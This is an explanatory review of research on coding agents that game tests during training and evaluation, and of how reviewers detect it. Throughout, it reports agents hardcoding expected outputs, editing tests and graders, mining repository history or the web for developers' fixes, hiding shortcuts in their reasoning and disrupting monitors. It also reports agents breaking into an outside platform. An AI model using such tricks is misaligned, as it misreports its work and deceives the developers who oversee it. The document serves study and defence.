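An agent can write code that passes the test cases without doing the task, like the prime-number script that prints the ten expected numbers. It can also store the expected output of every test in a table, or write code that behaves differently when a test calls it. To do this, the agent has to see the test cases or guess them from the task.

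An agent can also change how its attempt is scored. It might edit a failing test, alter the test tool's settings, or replace a program the grader relies on. This works when the agent's code and the grader share an environment, which is common. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an auditing agent that searches benchmarks for ways to score highly without solving anything. It scored nearly perfectly on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, and on SWE-bench Verified it needed only a nine-line addition to the repository. The audit proves that the loopholes exist, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary agents use them, because the auditing agent was looking for them on purpose.

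Finally, an agent can copy an existing fix instead of working one out. A task mined from a project's history already has a fix, and a carelessly built container may still hold the later history that includes it. Wang and colleagues describe a model called IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Better tests can't detect this, because a copied fix does repair the code. But a model rewarded for copying learns to look for fixes instead of writing them.

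Gaming the tests can be hard to distinguish from honest work. Human programmers also read a project's history, and an incomplete patch that passes a weak test may be an honest mistake.

### Why training makes gaming more common

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard task. Seven are honest and fail, and one games the tests and passes. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, so the gamed attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875 and each honest one gets −0.125. Training therefore reinforces only the gamed attempt. If the eighth attempt had also been honest and failed, the task would have had no effect on training.

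Standard GRPO also gives rare successes more weight, so one success from gaming the tests on a hard task can influence training more than a legitimate success on an easier one.

To see when gaming pays on average, let h be the chance that an honest attempt passes, q the chance that a gamed attempt passes, and g the share of attempts that game. The average reward is gq + (1 − g)h, so the credit for choosing to game is:

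q − [gq + (1 − g)h] = (1 − g)(q − h)

This is positive whenever q is larger than h. If honest work never succeeds on a task, gaming can fail nine times out of ten and still get positive credit. If honest work succeeds 90% of the time and gaming 60%, training discourages gaming.

An agent can also try the task honestly first and game the tests only if it gets stuck. If it notices when it is stuck and has enough turns left, its chance of passing becomes h + (1 − h)q, or 96% with the same numbers. A reward based only on tests therefore favours an agent that works honestly on easy tasks and games hard ones, and such an agent would look honest on an easy benchmark.

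An agent can learn to game the tests even if it rarely does so at first. In the first stage of their training, Golubev and colleagues generated 3,000 attempts per round. If an agent gamed one attempt in a thousand, each round would contain about three gamed attempts, and each one that passed would make further gaming more likely. Once every attempt at a task passes by gaming, the reward does nothing to steer the agent back to honest work.

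Penalizing long attempts can strengthen the incentive to game the tests, because gaming is often quicker than doing the task. Under the penalty Golubev and colleagues first used, an agent that gamed the tests in eight steps would receive twice the reward of one that properly fixed the code in 25.

### Tasks with no honest way to pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming on tasks where h is zero by design. They took problems from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the suite expects both values, so no ordinary function can pass. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also checked that the reference patch and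 an empty patch both failed.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore counted every pass as gaming.

The newest of the eight models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off version. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as recognising the test case or changing how the program compares values.

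The one-off results may partly reflect the agents' trust in the tests, since a programmer who sees a test contradict the description might reasonably assume the description is out of date. This explanation is weaker for the conflicting version, where the tests contradict each other.

The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, its rate fell from 54% to 9% when the agent could end the attempt by asking for human help. A rate measured under one set of instructions is therefore hard to compare with a rate from another benchmark.

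These experiments don't show where the habit came from. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the effect of training directly by using reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in coding environments with known loopholes. They then tested it on *ImpossibleBench* tasks it hadn't trained on. Its gaming rate rose from 3% to 38% on the contest problems and slightly on the SWE-bench tasks.

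Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a written set of rules, one of which forbids gaming an evaluation. These versions learned to game the coding tasks too. Because the researchers chose the environments for their loopholes, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning teaches gaming when gaming works, but not how often ordinary training environments reward it.

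### Tasks with both an honest route and a shortcut

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut when honest work would also succeed, unlike on impossible tasks, where cheating is the only way to pass. Its multi-step tasks involve cleaning data, analysing logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records. As in common evaluation set-ups, the agent can read the checking program and some leftover metadata. The prompt mentions neither cheating nor monitoring. A grader outside the agent's environment checks the result, and a set of rules searches the log for exploits. A manual check of 100 runs found that three of the 50 flagged as exploits were not exploits, and that the rules had missed none in the other 50.

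In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 instead used two commands to find a file of precomputed answers and copy them. In another task, the agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, figured out that it never loaded the model, and submitted made-up figures with an empty model file.

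The benchmark's main comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned only by reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Each model had about 275 scored results, so these rates correspond to roughly 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero.

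The difference is much too large to be chance, but Thaman describes the comparison as observational because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining. R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning and without the imitation of good examples that V3 had, and either could have raised its rate. The breakdown by type of task is also hard to trust. At the stated sample sizes, each model has about 70 results per type, so even one exploit would give a rate of about 1.4%, but V3's reported rates are all between 0.4% and 0.8%.

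Among the 13 models, all from 2024 or 2025, those that relied most on reinforcement learning for reasoning had the highest exploit rates. This pattern also held within each company's models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of 0%, so strong performance on these tasks doesn't require exploits.

Thaman then made the tasks harder to solve honestly, for example by adding data and tightening time limits, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The median number of commands in successful honest attempts rose from 12 to 23.

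| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for every model, though some of the increases, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's, could be due to chance. This fits the arithmetic above, because a lower h with the same q makes gaming more attractive. Exploits also became more common in longer chains of tasks, rising sharply at the fifth step, which is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself.

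### Large programs and visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied programs too large for a person to review comfortably. Its 30 tasks range from a parser with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check combinations of the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows in separate queries, and a hidden test checks both in one query.

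The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly all of the newest models, which included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, passed almost every visible test, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched for solutions. Large gaps were more common in large programs. For each tenfold increase in code size, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

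In the most extreme case, an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex had to write a C compiler. It used an existing compiler to work out the correct output of every visible test program and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its submission recognised each test program and returned the stored output instead of compiling the code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it had the higher visible score. No model was being trained here, but group comparison would have made the same choice:

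| Candidate | Advantage from visible tests | Advantage from hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.97 − 0.75 = +0.22 | 0 − 0.215 = −0.215 |
| Genuine compiler | 0.53 − 0.75 = −0.22 | 0.43 − 0.215 = +0.215 |

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which is too broad. When they read the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the large gaps came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't handle columns from a joined table. A programmer who relied too much on the visible tests might make the same mistake without meaning to cheat.

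This also explains why SpecBench and *ImpossibleBench* appear to conflict. Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, while Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed *ImpossibleBench* more. SpecBench's gap depends mostly on how well a model designs a large program, which stronger models do better. No honest solution can pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench*, so greater ability can only help a model get around them.

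### Searching for the answer

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, examined whether agents search for an existing fix even when none is available. The test used 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per model. The agents had no network access and could read files but not change them. Gui also removed all later commits from each project's history, so the fix was nowhere in the environment.

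The study counts attempts to find the answer and sorts them into three levels by how far the agent went. At the lowest level, the agent looks through the version history for later changes. At the next, it searches the version-control system's internal storage for deleted changes. At the highest, it leaves the repository and searches the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. The study doesn't count ordinary reading of the history or reproducing a fix from memory.

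Nearly every model made such attempts, usually after honest work had stalled, but the rates varied widely. MiniMax M3.1 Flash made them in nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. The only action counted against Kimi K2.7 Code on those tasks was a query about installed packages, which Gui considers ordinary engineering in a task about a build failure. Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, had the same single entry across all 20 tasks. The study didn't include GPT or Qwen models.

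The sample is too small and selective to show how common the behaviour is in everyday work. Gui chose tasks that models solved inconsistently and that were meant to be hard enough to provoke gaming. The agents also couldn't edit or test anything, so they could do little except read and search. Some of the counted actions, such as listing installed libraries, could have been honest work in other tasks.

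Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, because searching the history would have been a reliable way to pass there. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole repository and that the fix might still be in it. But the model could also have learned this from text about benchmarks, and searching widely is a natural response to being stuck. The study did not train any models or compare any before and after training, so the claim remains unproven.

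### What gaming does to measurements of ability

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it recovered hidden source code that described the expected answer.

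The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the resulting estimate is extremely uncertain. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

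The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* ranks Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the data don't support a ranking, because 16 hours is well inside the interval for METR's lowest estimate. A training run that relies only on its tests counts every successful cheat as a solved task, as the last row of the table does.

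It is unclear whether newer models game less. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without production safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. However, OpenAI was testing its own models, and leaving the permitted scope is only one form of gaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

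*CheatBench* (2026) plants clues that lead to the answers and records whether agents find and use them. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and used a larger share of those they found. This gives some reason for caution, though the comparison covers only 69 examples, all outside programming.

### Whether gaming spreads to other misconduct

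Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to game coding tasks also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' goals. The experiment used Anthropic's own models and training environments, so outside researchers couldn't repeat it exactly. Two later attempts with open models got different results.

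In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reproduction by Golechha, Black and Bloom. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion on programming-contest problems. Three tricks would pass the tests on any problem. In one version, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the tricks, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers about them.

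The models in the prompted version generally learned to game the tests. In the version with invented documents, both Olmo models learned to do so but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards, with two training runs for each model.

| Model trained on documents | General questions | Questions about its goals and values | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
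|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Some misconduct appeared, but most of it was in one evaluation, and two runs of the same model could differ by more than 20 points. Gaming the tests may not have caused all of the misconduct, because training on the documents raised the average misconduct score of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect.

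In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used neither the documents nor the hints. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a larger open model, in varied coding environments with loopholes. Both models discovered how to game the tests on their own, and the behavior partly carried over to unfamiliar environments. But their misconduct rates stayed close to zero on the six evaluations from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training.

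The researchers tried to provoke wider misconduct. Midway through training, they began telling the model in a prompt that gaming was unsafe and completely unacceptable, so it would have to disobey to earn rewards. The gaming rate dropped briefly and then recovered, but the model behaved no worse elsewhere.

| | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 |
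| How the model learned about the tricks | From a prompt or invented documents | By trial and error |
| Tricks | Three that work on every problem | Many, often specific to a task |
| Other misconduct | Some, mostly in one or two evaluations | Close to none |

The choice of models may explain much of the difference. GPT-OSS 120B appears in both studies, with similar results. In the UK institute's prompted version, its misconduct barely increased, and with documents and prompts together, its score fell. Most of the misconduct came from Olmo, which Golechha and colleagues trained from early checkpoints. GPT-OSS and Kimi had already been through their developers' full training, which may have made their general behaviour harder to change. But Yudelson and Ivanov could still make both broadly misaligned by having them imitate bad examples.

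Telling the model about the tricks in advance could also matter. Documents that label many tricks "reward hacking" might teach the model to see them as one kind of bad behaviour, so that using one changes how it behaves in general. A model that discovers the tricks by itself might learn only that they work. However, the documents can't be the whole explanation, because both the Anthropic study and the UK reproduction found some misconduct when they used prompts without documents. Prompts that name the tricks might have a similar effect.

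The effect of training on a wider variety of tricks is harder to predict. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise three tricks, and that a wider range might teach it a more general habit of seeking rewards, leading to more misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider range but found less misconduct. They suggest that their models learned separate techniques, which would also explain why the models often missed unfamiliar loopholes. But they acknowledge that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned, especially for Kimi.

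A difference in the training algorithm is less likely to explain Yudelson and Ivanov's low rates of misconduct. Some of the UK runs penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. Misconduct was less common in those runs, though the model's reasoning more often described an honest solution while its code gamed the tests. Yudelson and Ivanov used no such penalty, so it can't explain their low rates.

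The evaluations may miss some misconduct. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their more misaligned models that it was being evaluated, it misbehaved less than when they told it to act ethically. The effect was small and they tested only two models this way, but it means a misconduct rate near zero could partly reflect the model recognising that it is being tested. To isolate the effect of the documents and hints, researchers would need to train the same model with and without them in the same environments, and ensure that it learned to game the tests equally often in both cases.

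## What an action trace shows about how a patch was made

Two agents can submit the same patch even if one found the bug and the other just found the developers' fix. The tests run only on the finished code, so both attempts get the same reward. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pair of attempts at a task that involves matching billing records that belong to the same customer. In one attempt, the agent wrote a program that compared the records. In the other, it downloaded the answers from the task's public repository and converted them to the required format. Both attempts passed. A reviewer needs the action trace, the record of what the agent did, to tell them apart.

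### What each part of a trace can prove

A trace usually contains the agent's reasoning text, its commands and their outputs, in order. Gui's traces also record whether the harness allowed each command. Each part answers a different question:

| Part of the trace | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The aim the model stated | Whether the model left something out |
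| Command | What the agent tried to do | Whether the command worked |
| Output | What information the agent received | Whether it used the information |
| Successive edits | When each change appeared | Where the idea came from |
| Test runs | What the agent knew about its results | Whether hidden tests pass |
| Final patch | What the agent submitted | How it arrived at the patch |

Zheng and colleagues point out that an action trace shows what an agent attempted, but only the grader's source code shows which attempts could have affected the score. The score records then show whether they did.

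In one case, the agent had to write a program that generates movements for a simulated robot. The program also altered the checker's model of the robot to make the task easier, but only when the checker ran the program. The trace contains only ordinary edits to the agent's own file, so a reviewer has to read the file to notice the trick. The edit history helps rule out an accident, because one revision corrected how the program found the robot model during checking.

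A reviewer also needs to read more than the beginning or end of a trace. In the 314 gamed attempts that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first try at a shortcut came 60% of the way through, usually after legitimate work.

### A short trace with comments

Here is an invented attempt at the duration library from earlier. The parser returns inside a loop after reading the first unit, so "1h30m" gives 3,600 seconds instead of 5,400. Moving the return line out of the loop fixes the bug.

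| Step | Action and output | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for `parse_duration` and finds it in `duration.py` | The agent is looking for the relevant code |
| 2 | Runs the function on "1h30m" and gets 3600 | It has reproduced the bug |
| 3 | Reads `duration.py` | It has seen the faulty line but may not have recognised it |
| 4 | Lists the last three commits to the file, all older than the task | It is finding out how the code developed, which is ordinary work |
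| 5 | Searches all branches for commits that mention "minutes" and finds one newer than the task | It may be looking for the fix |
| 6 | Opens that commit, which contains the developers' change | It has seen the solution |
| 7 | Moves the return line out of the loop | The edit matches the commit |
| 8 | Runs the project's tests, and only the two that need a database fail | It has checked the patch |
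| 9 | Submits the patch | The patch alone gives no sign of steps 5 and 6 |

If the agent had instead printed the running total in steps 5 and 6 and noticed that the loop stopped after one unit, the patch, the test results and the reward would all have been the same.

The trace shows that the agent saw the fix before making the edit, so the attempt is poor evidence of an independent repair. But the agent had already read the faulty line in step 3 and might have repaired it without seeing the fix.

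### Separate tools and shell commands

Harness design affects how easily a reviewer can interpret each step. With separate tools, as in SWE-MILE's harness, each call shows the kind of action and usually the file. A test tool could do the same for test runs. In a shell, a single line can run a script called `fix.py`, start the tests and discard all but the last line of output. The reviewer then has to read the script to find out what the line changed, and the names of any failing tests may be lost.

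Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, audited agents that worked entirely through a shell and used language models to interpret the agents' commands. Zheng and colleagues wrote a parser with rules for each common program, so that it doesn't mistake an option for a file name. The parser also finds web addresses inside commands, including short Python programs. If it can't interpret part of a command, it marks that part as opaque and the system won't certify the attempt. The parser can still miss network connections that a program opens at a lower level.

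Separate tools don't fully solve the problem either, because an agent can bypass them if the harness also offers a shell. Tool call labels can also mislead, since the same label may refer to a shell command in one harness and a file in another. The parser therefore relies on the contents of the call.

### Seven behaviours and how often they succeeded

*The Verification Horizon* reports an automated review of traces from the training of a Qwen-Turbo model. The Qwen Team had already removed later commits from the repositories and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. The review looked for seven behaviours that might let an agent pass without properly debugging the code:

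| Behaviour | Typical evidence | Share of attempts | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a solution | Downloads the pull request's changes or applies a saved reference patch | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up the fix | Searches online for the exact issue title | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Mining the project's history | Searches commits or tags for the future fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Patching for the evaluator | Chooses an edit because of how the grader might work | 8.78% | 56.39% |
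| Overfitting to visible tests | Writes code that recognises a test's sample input | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with expected results | Weakens an assertion or skips a test | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the grading program | Changes test selection, time limits or settings | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| All attempts | | | 59.99% |

Only the first two behaviours, in which the agent looks for outside information, were associated with above-average success. The team suggests that its precautions removed much of the benefit of the other five. Those precautions couldn't stop an agent from looking up a solution on tasks that still had network access.

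The correlation between retrieving a solution and passing was only +0.054, on a scale from −1 to 1, mainly because retrieval was rare. Even so, about one in twenty passing attempts involved a retrieved solution (0.0432 × 0.7234 / 0.5999 = 5.2%).

### Why these rates don't show what caused success

Tampering with the grading program went with a pass rate 18.5 points below average, but this doesn't mean that tampering lowered an agent's chance of passing. Agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck, and they get stuck mainly on hard tasks. The invented numbers below show how this can reverse the apparent effect:

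| Tasks | Attempts with tampering | Passed | Attempts without tampering | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 90% | 480 | 80% |
| Hard | 80 | 30% | 420 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 42% | 900 | 52% |

Here tampering raises the pass rate by 10 points on both easy and hard tasks, but attempts with tampering pass less often overall because most of them are on hard tasks.

The high pass rate after retrieving a solution could be misleading in the same way. Agents could download solutions only on tasks with network access, and those tasks may have been easier than average. Solutions may also be easier to find for well-documented bugs, which could be easier to fix anyway. An agent might also solve a task first and then download the reference patch to check its work.

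Comparing attempts at the same task would remove some of these problems, though an agent might still behave differently in attempts that are going badly. An experiment that changes what agents can do gives stronger evidence. When Ludwig and colleagues turned off network access, three models' pass rates on the multilingual version of SWE-bench fell by 9 to 13 points. On a second benchmark, where successful shortcuts were much rarer, they fell by only 1.5 to 4.4 points. This suggests that online solutions helped, although turning off the network also prevents agents from reading documentation and installing packages.

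### When ordinary work becomes a shortcut

An agent can use the same search of a project's history to learn why the code looks the way it does or to find a future fix, so researchers have to decide which searches count as ordinary work. Ludwig and colleagues allow agents to read the starting commit and everything before it, but count a search for later commits as an attempted shortcut. Gui also treats a routine listing of all branches as honest, because it can show newer commits even when the agent isn't looking for them. Step 5 of the invented trace falls between these rules, but opening the newer commit in step 6 is much harder to defend.

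The agent's aim is clearer in an example from the Qwen Team's review, where it considers what a pull request with a particular number contained, then searches the history for that number. Another of the team's examples is less convincing. The agent was told not to change Django's tests, so it created a separate test file to reproduce the bug. The team lists this as tampering with expected results because a leftover file could affect the evaluation, but acknowledges that the agent may only have been trying to reproduce the bug. If the review counted many cases like this one, the 3.69% in the table includes some legitimate work.

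Recall is even harder to classify. A model that saw the project's later code in training may write the fix from memory, without running any command that reveals this. The trace then looks the same as if the model had worked out the fix in a single step. A reviewer can notice recall only if the model mentions it in its reasoning or the patch contains a detail that couldn't have come from the task, such as the Django parameter that GPT-5.2 remembered in OpenAI's audit.

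Ludwig and colleagues count writing code from memory as a shortcut, while Gui counts it as honest because the model already had the knowledge when the attempt began. With the network off, Ludwig and colleagues' reviewers found successful shortcuts in 34.0% of one model's attempts at the multilingual SWE-bench tasks, and code written from memory in 33.9%. Under Gui's definition, the model's shortcut rate would be close to zero.

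### How well automated reviewers agree with people

Ludwig and colleagues had three language models read each trace and decide by majority vote whether the agent tried a shortcut and whether it helped. To check these verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 400 attempts by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, covering 100 tasks under four conditions. Their labels matched the models' verdicts 87.8% of the time on whether the agent tried a shortcut and 82.3% of the time on whether it helped, including cases where neither the researchers nor the models found one.

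The averages combine conditions with very different results. The table shows how many of the 100 attempts in each condition had a successful shortcut according to the people, the models or both. In two conditions, the prompt told the agent not to use outside solutions or its memory of the project's code.

| Condition | People | Models | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, network on | 88 | 91 | 86 |
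| Standard prompt, network off | 24 | 30 | 12 |
| Shortcuts forbidden, network on | 33 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcuts forbidden, network off | 11 | 6 | 3 |

The models were reliable when shortcuts were common and agents could download the answer. With the network off and the standard prompt, people and models flagged similar numbers of cases as shortcuts, but only 12 cases were flagged by both. Overall, their verdicts agreed 70% of the time, compared with about 60% expected by chance at these rates. Nearly all the cases the models flagged in this condition were for recall, the shortcut that leaves the least evidence.

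When the prompt forbade shortcuts and the network was on, the reviewer models missed 23 of the 33 successes that people found. So a low rate from an automated reviewer can mean that it missed most of the cases. The researchers favoured tasks whose results differed between conditions, so these counts don't represent the whole benchmark. Only one person labelled each attempt, so it's unknown how often two people would disagree. One of the three reviewer models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, was also reviewing its own attempts.

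High agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee correct labels, because they can make the same mistakes. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, compared labels from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The two models agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 clear cases. When the models agreed with each other, the human still disagreed in 5 of 23 cases. The sample was small, and the researchers did not intend it as an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

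A reviewer can also flag the right attempt for the wrong reason. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) therefore scores detectors first on whether they recognise a hack and then on whether their explanation matches the category assigned by humans. A language model judges the match, and knowing the correct category could make it too generous.

Zheng and colleagues got much worse results from a reviewer that saw only the task, the trace and the test outcome. This reviewer was right about 36% of the time. By majority vote over three trials, it flagged 35% of the gamed attempts and 62.5% of the honest ones as gaming. They conclude that a trace alone has too little information. But a reviewer with no useful information should flag both groups equally often, so the model may also have used a different definition of gaming from the human labellers.

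Their own system, which also uses records from the evaluation infrastructure, gave no verdict on 18 of the 144 runs and was right on 96% of the rest. This test isn't directly comparable with the other one, partly because 34 of the runs simply executed a reference solution and were easy to classify.

The two studies probably differ in some of their results because they examined different kinds of shortcuts. Ludwig and colleagues looked for retrieved or remembered solutions, and a download appears directly in the commands. Many of Zheng and colleagues' cases depended on what happened inside the grader.

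### What the reasoning text adds

Reasoning text can reveal an aim that isn't clear from the commands. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, the agent considers whether to restore a test file because the grader might have replaced it. Restoring a file is an ordinary action, so without the reasoning a reviewer wouldn't know that the agent was thinking about the grader. In Gui's traces, one model writes that it remembers a fix in the upstream project, then tries to download the code.

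However, a model can use a shortcut without mentioning it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used a language model to classify the reasoning in confirmed hacks by four small models:

| Model | Acknowledged the hack | Hid or disguised it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 99.6% |
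| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 100.0% |

A reviewer who relied on admissions would find about 70% of the hacks by the Qwen models and almost none by the other two. The differences may reflect how each model writes more than any wish to deceive. A small model might not mention the trick simply because its reasoning is short or vague.

The labels are also uncertain. The researchers compared reviewers on 491 hacks by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-5.5 labeled the reasoning deceptive in 35.4% of them, while a person found deception in 24.0% of a random sample of 150. Their labels matched on 87.3% of that sample. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 as their main reviewer because its labels matched the person's more often than the other models' did.

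A clear admission is therefore much stronger evidence than silence. Training can also make the reasoning less revealing, as the penalty did in some of Golechha and colleagues' runs.

### Looking for evidence inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model's network computes as it processes and generates text. A probe is a small classifier meant to detect something from these numbers, such as whether the model is being deceptive. In principle, a probe might detect that the model remembered a fix or had an unstated aim, even when the trace shows no sign of either.

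EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment for studying such methods, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and the environment also includes a secure verifier. A program that passes the flawed verifier but fails the secure one may be a hack. This provides labels without anyone reading the reasoning. But some of these programs turned out to be honest attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier had missed, so even here a difference in test results doesn't prove gaming.

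To evaluate a probe, researchers need a model that games the tests often enough. Qwen 3 models learned to do this very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then trained models on examples of 13 of 26 exploit types and tested them on the rest. Without a request to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. When asked to look, both found about 35%, so the models seem to differ in how readily they use exploits rather than in their ability to find them.

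EleutherAI planned to continue with GPT-OSS 20B. Its published results cover how models learn to use exploits, not how well probes detect them, so they don't yet show whether activations reveal anything a reader of the trace would miss.

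## Preventing and penalising test gaming during training

A reviewer who reads traces finds gaming only after it has happened. To keep a model from learning to game tests, a developer can remove shortcuts before training starts, grade with tests that shortcuts are less likely to pass, or lower the reward for attempts that used a shortcut, even if they passed.

Forbidding shortcuts in the prompt is easier than any of these, but less reliable. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), a small study of agents that set up software projects, the agents replaced missing components with fakes less often when told not to, but some still did, and a few broke a rule they had just quoted.

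### Closing shortcuts in the environment

The developer should delete any commits made after the task, because agents use them. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a training system for agents, reports that agents found the reference solution in the project's history during training. A thorough clean-up also covers other branches, tags and the version-control system's internal storage. Even then, agents can keep looking for the solution, as the Qwen Team's agents did.

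An agent with internet access can find the same fix online, so the developer should turn off the network for tasks that don't need it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since concluded that it should train frontier models without any live internet access. Training this way requires the developer to install every package in advance or provide local copies.

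An agent may also change the tests, so the grader should restore the original test files before running them. Restoring only the files that the developers' pull request changed, as SWE-bench does, is not enough, because other files the agent creates can affect how the tests run. A safer method is to start from a fresh copy of the repository, apply only the agent's changes to the source code, and add the tests last.

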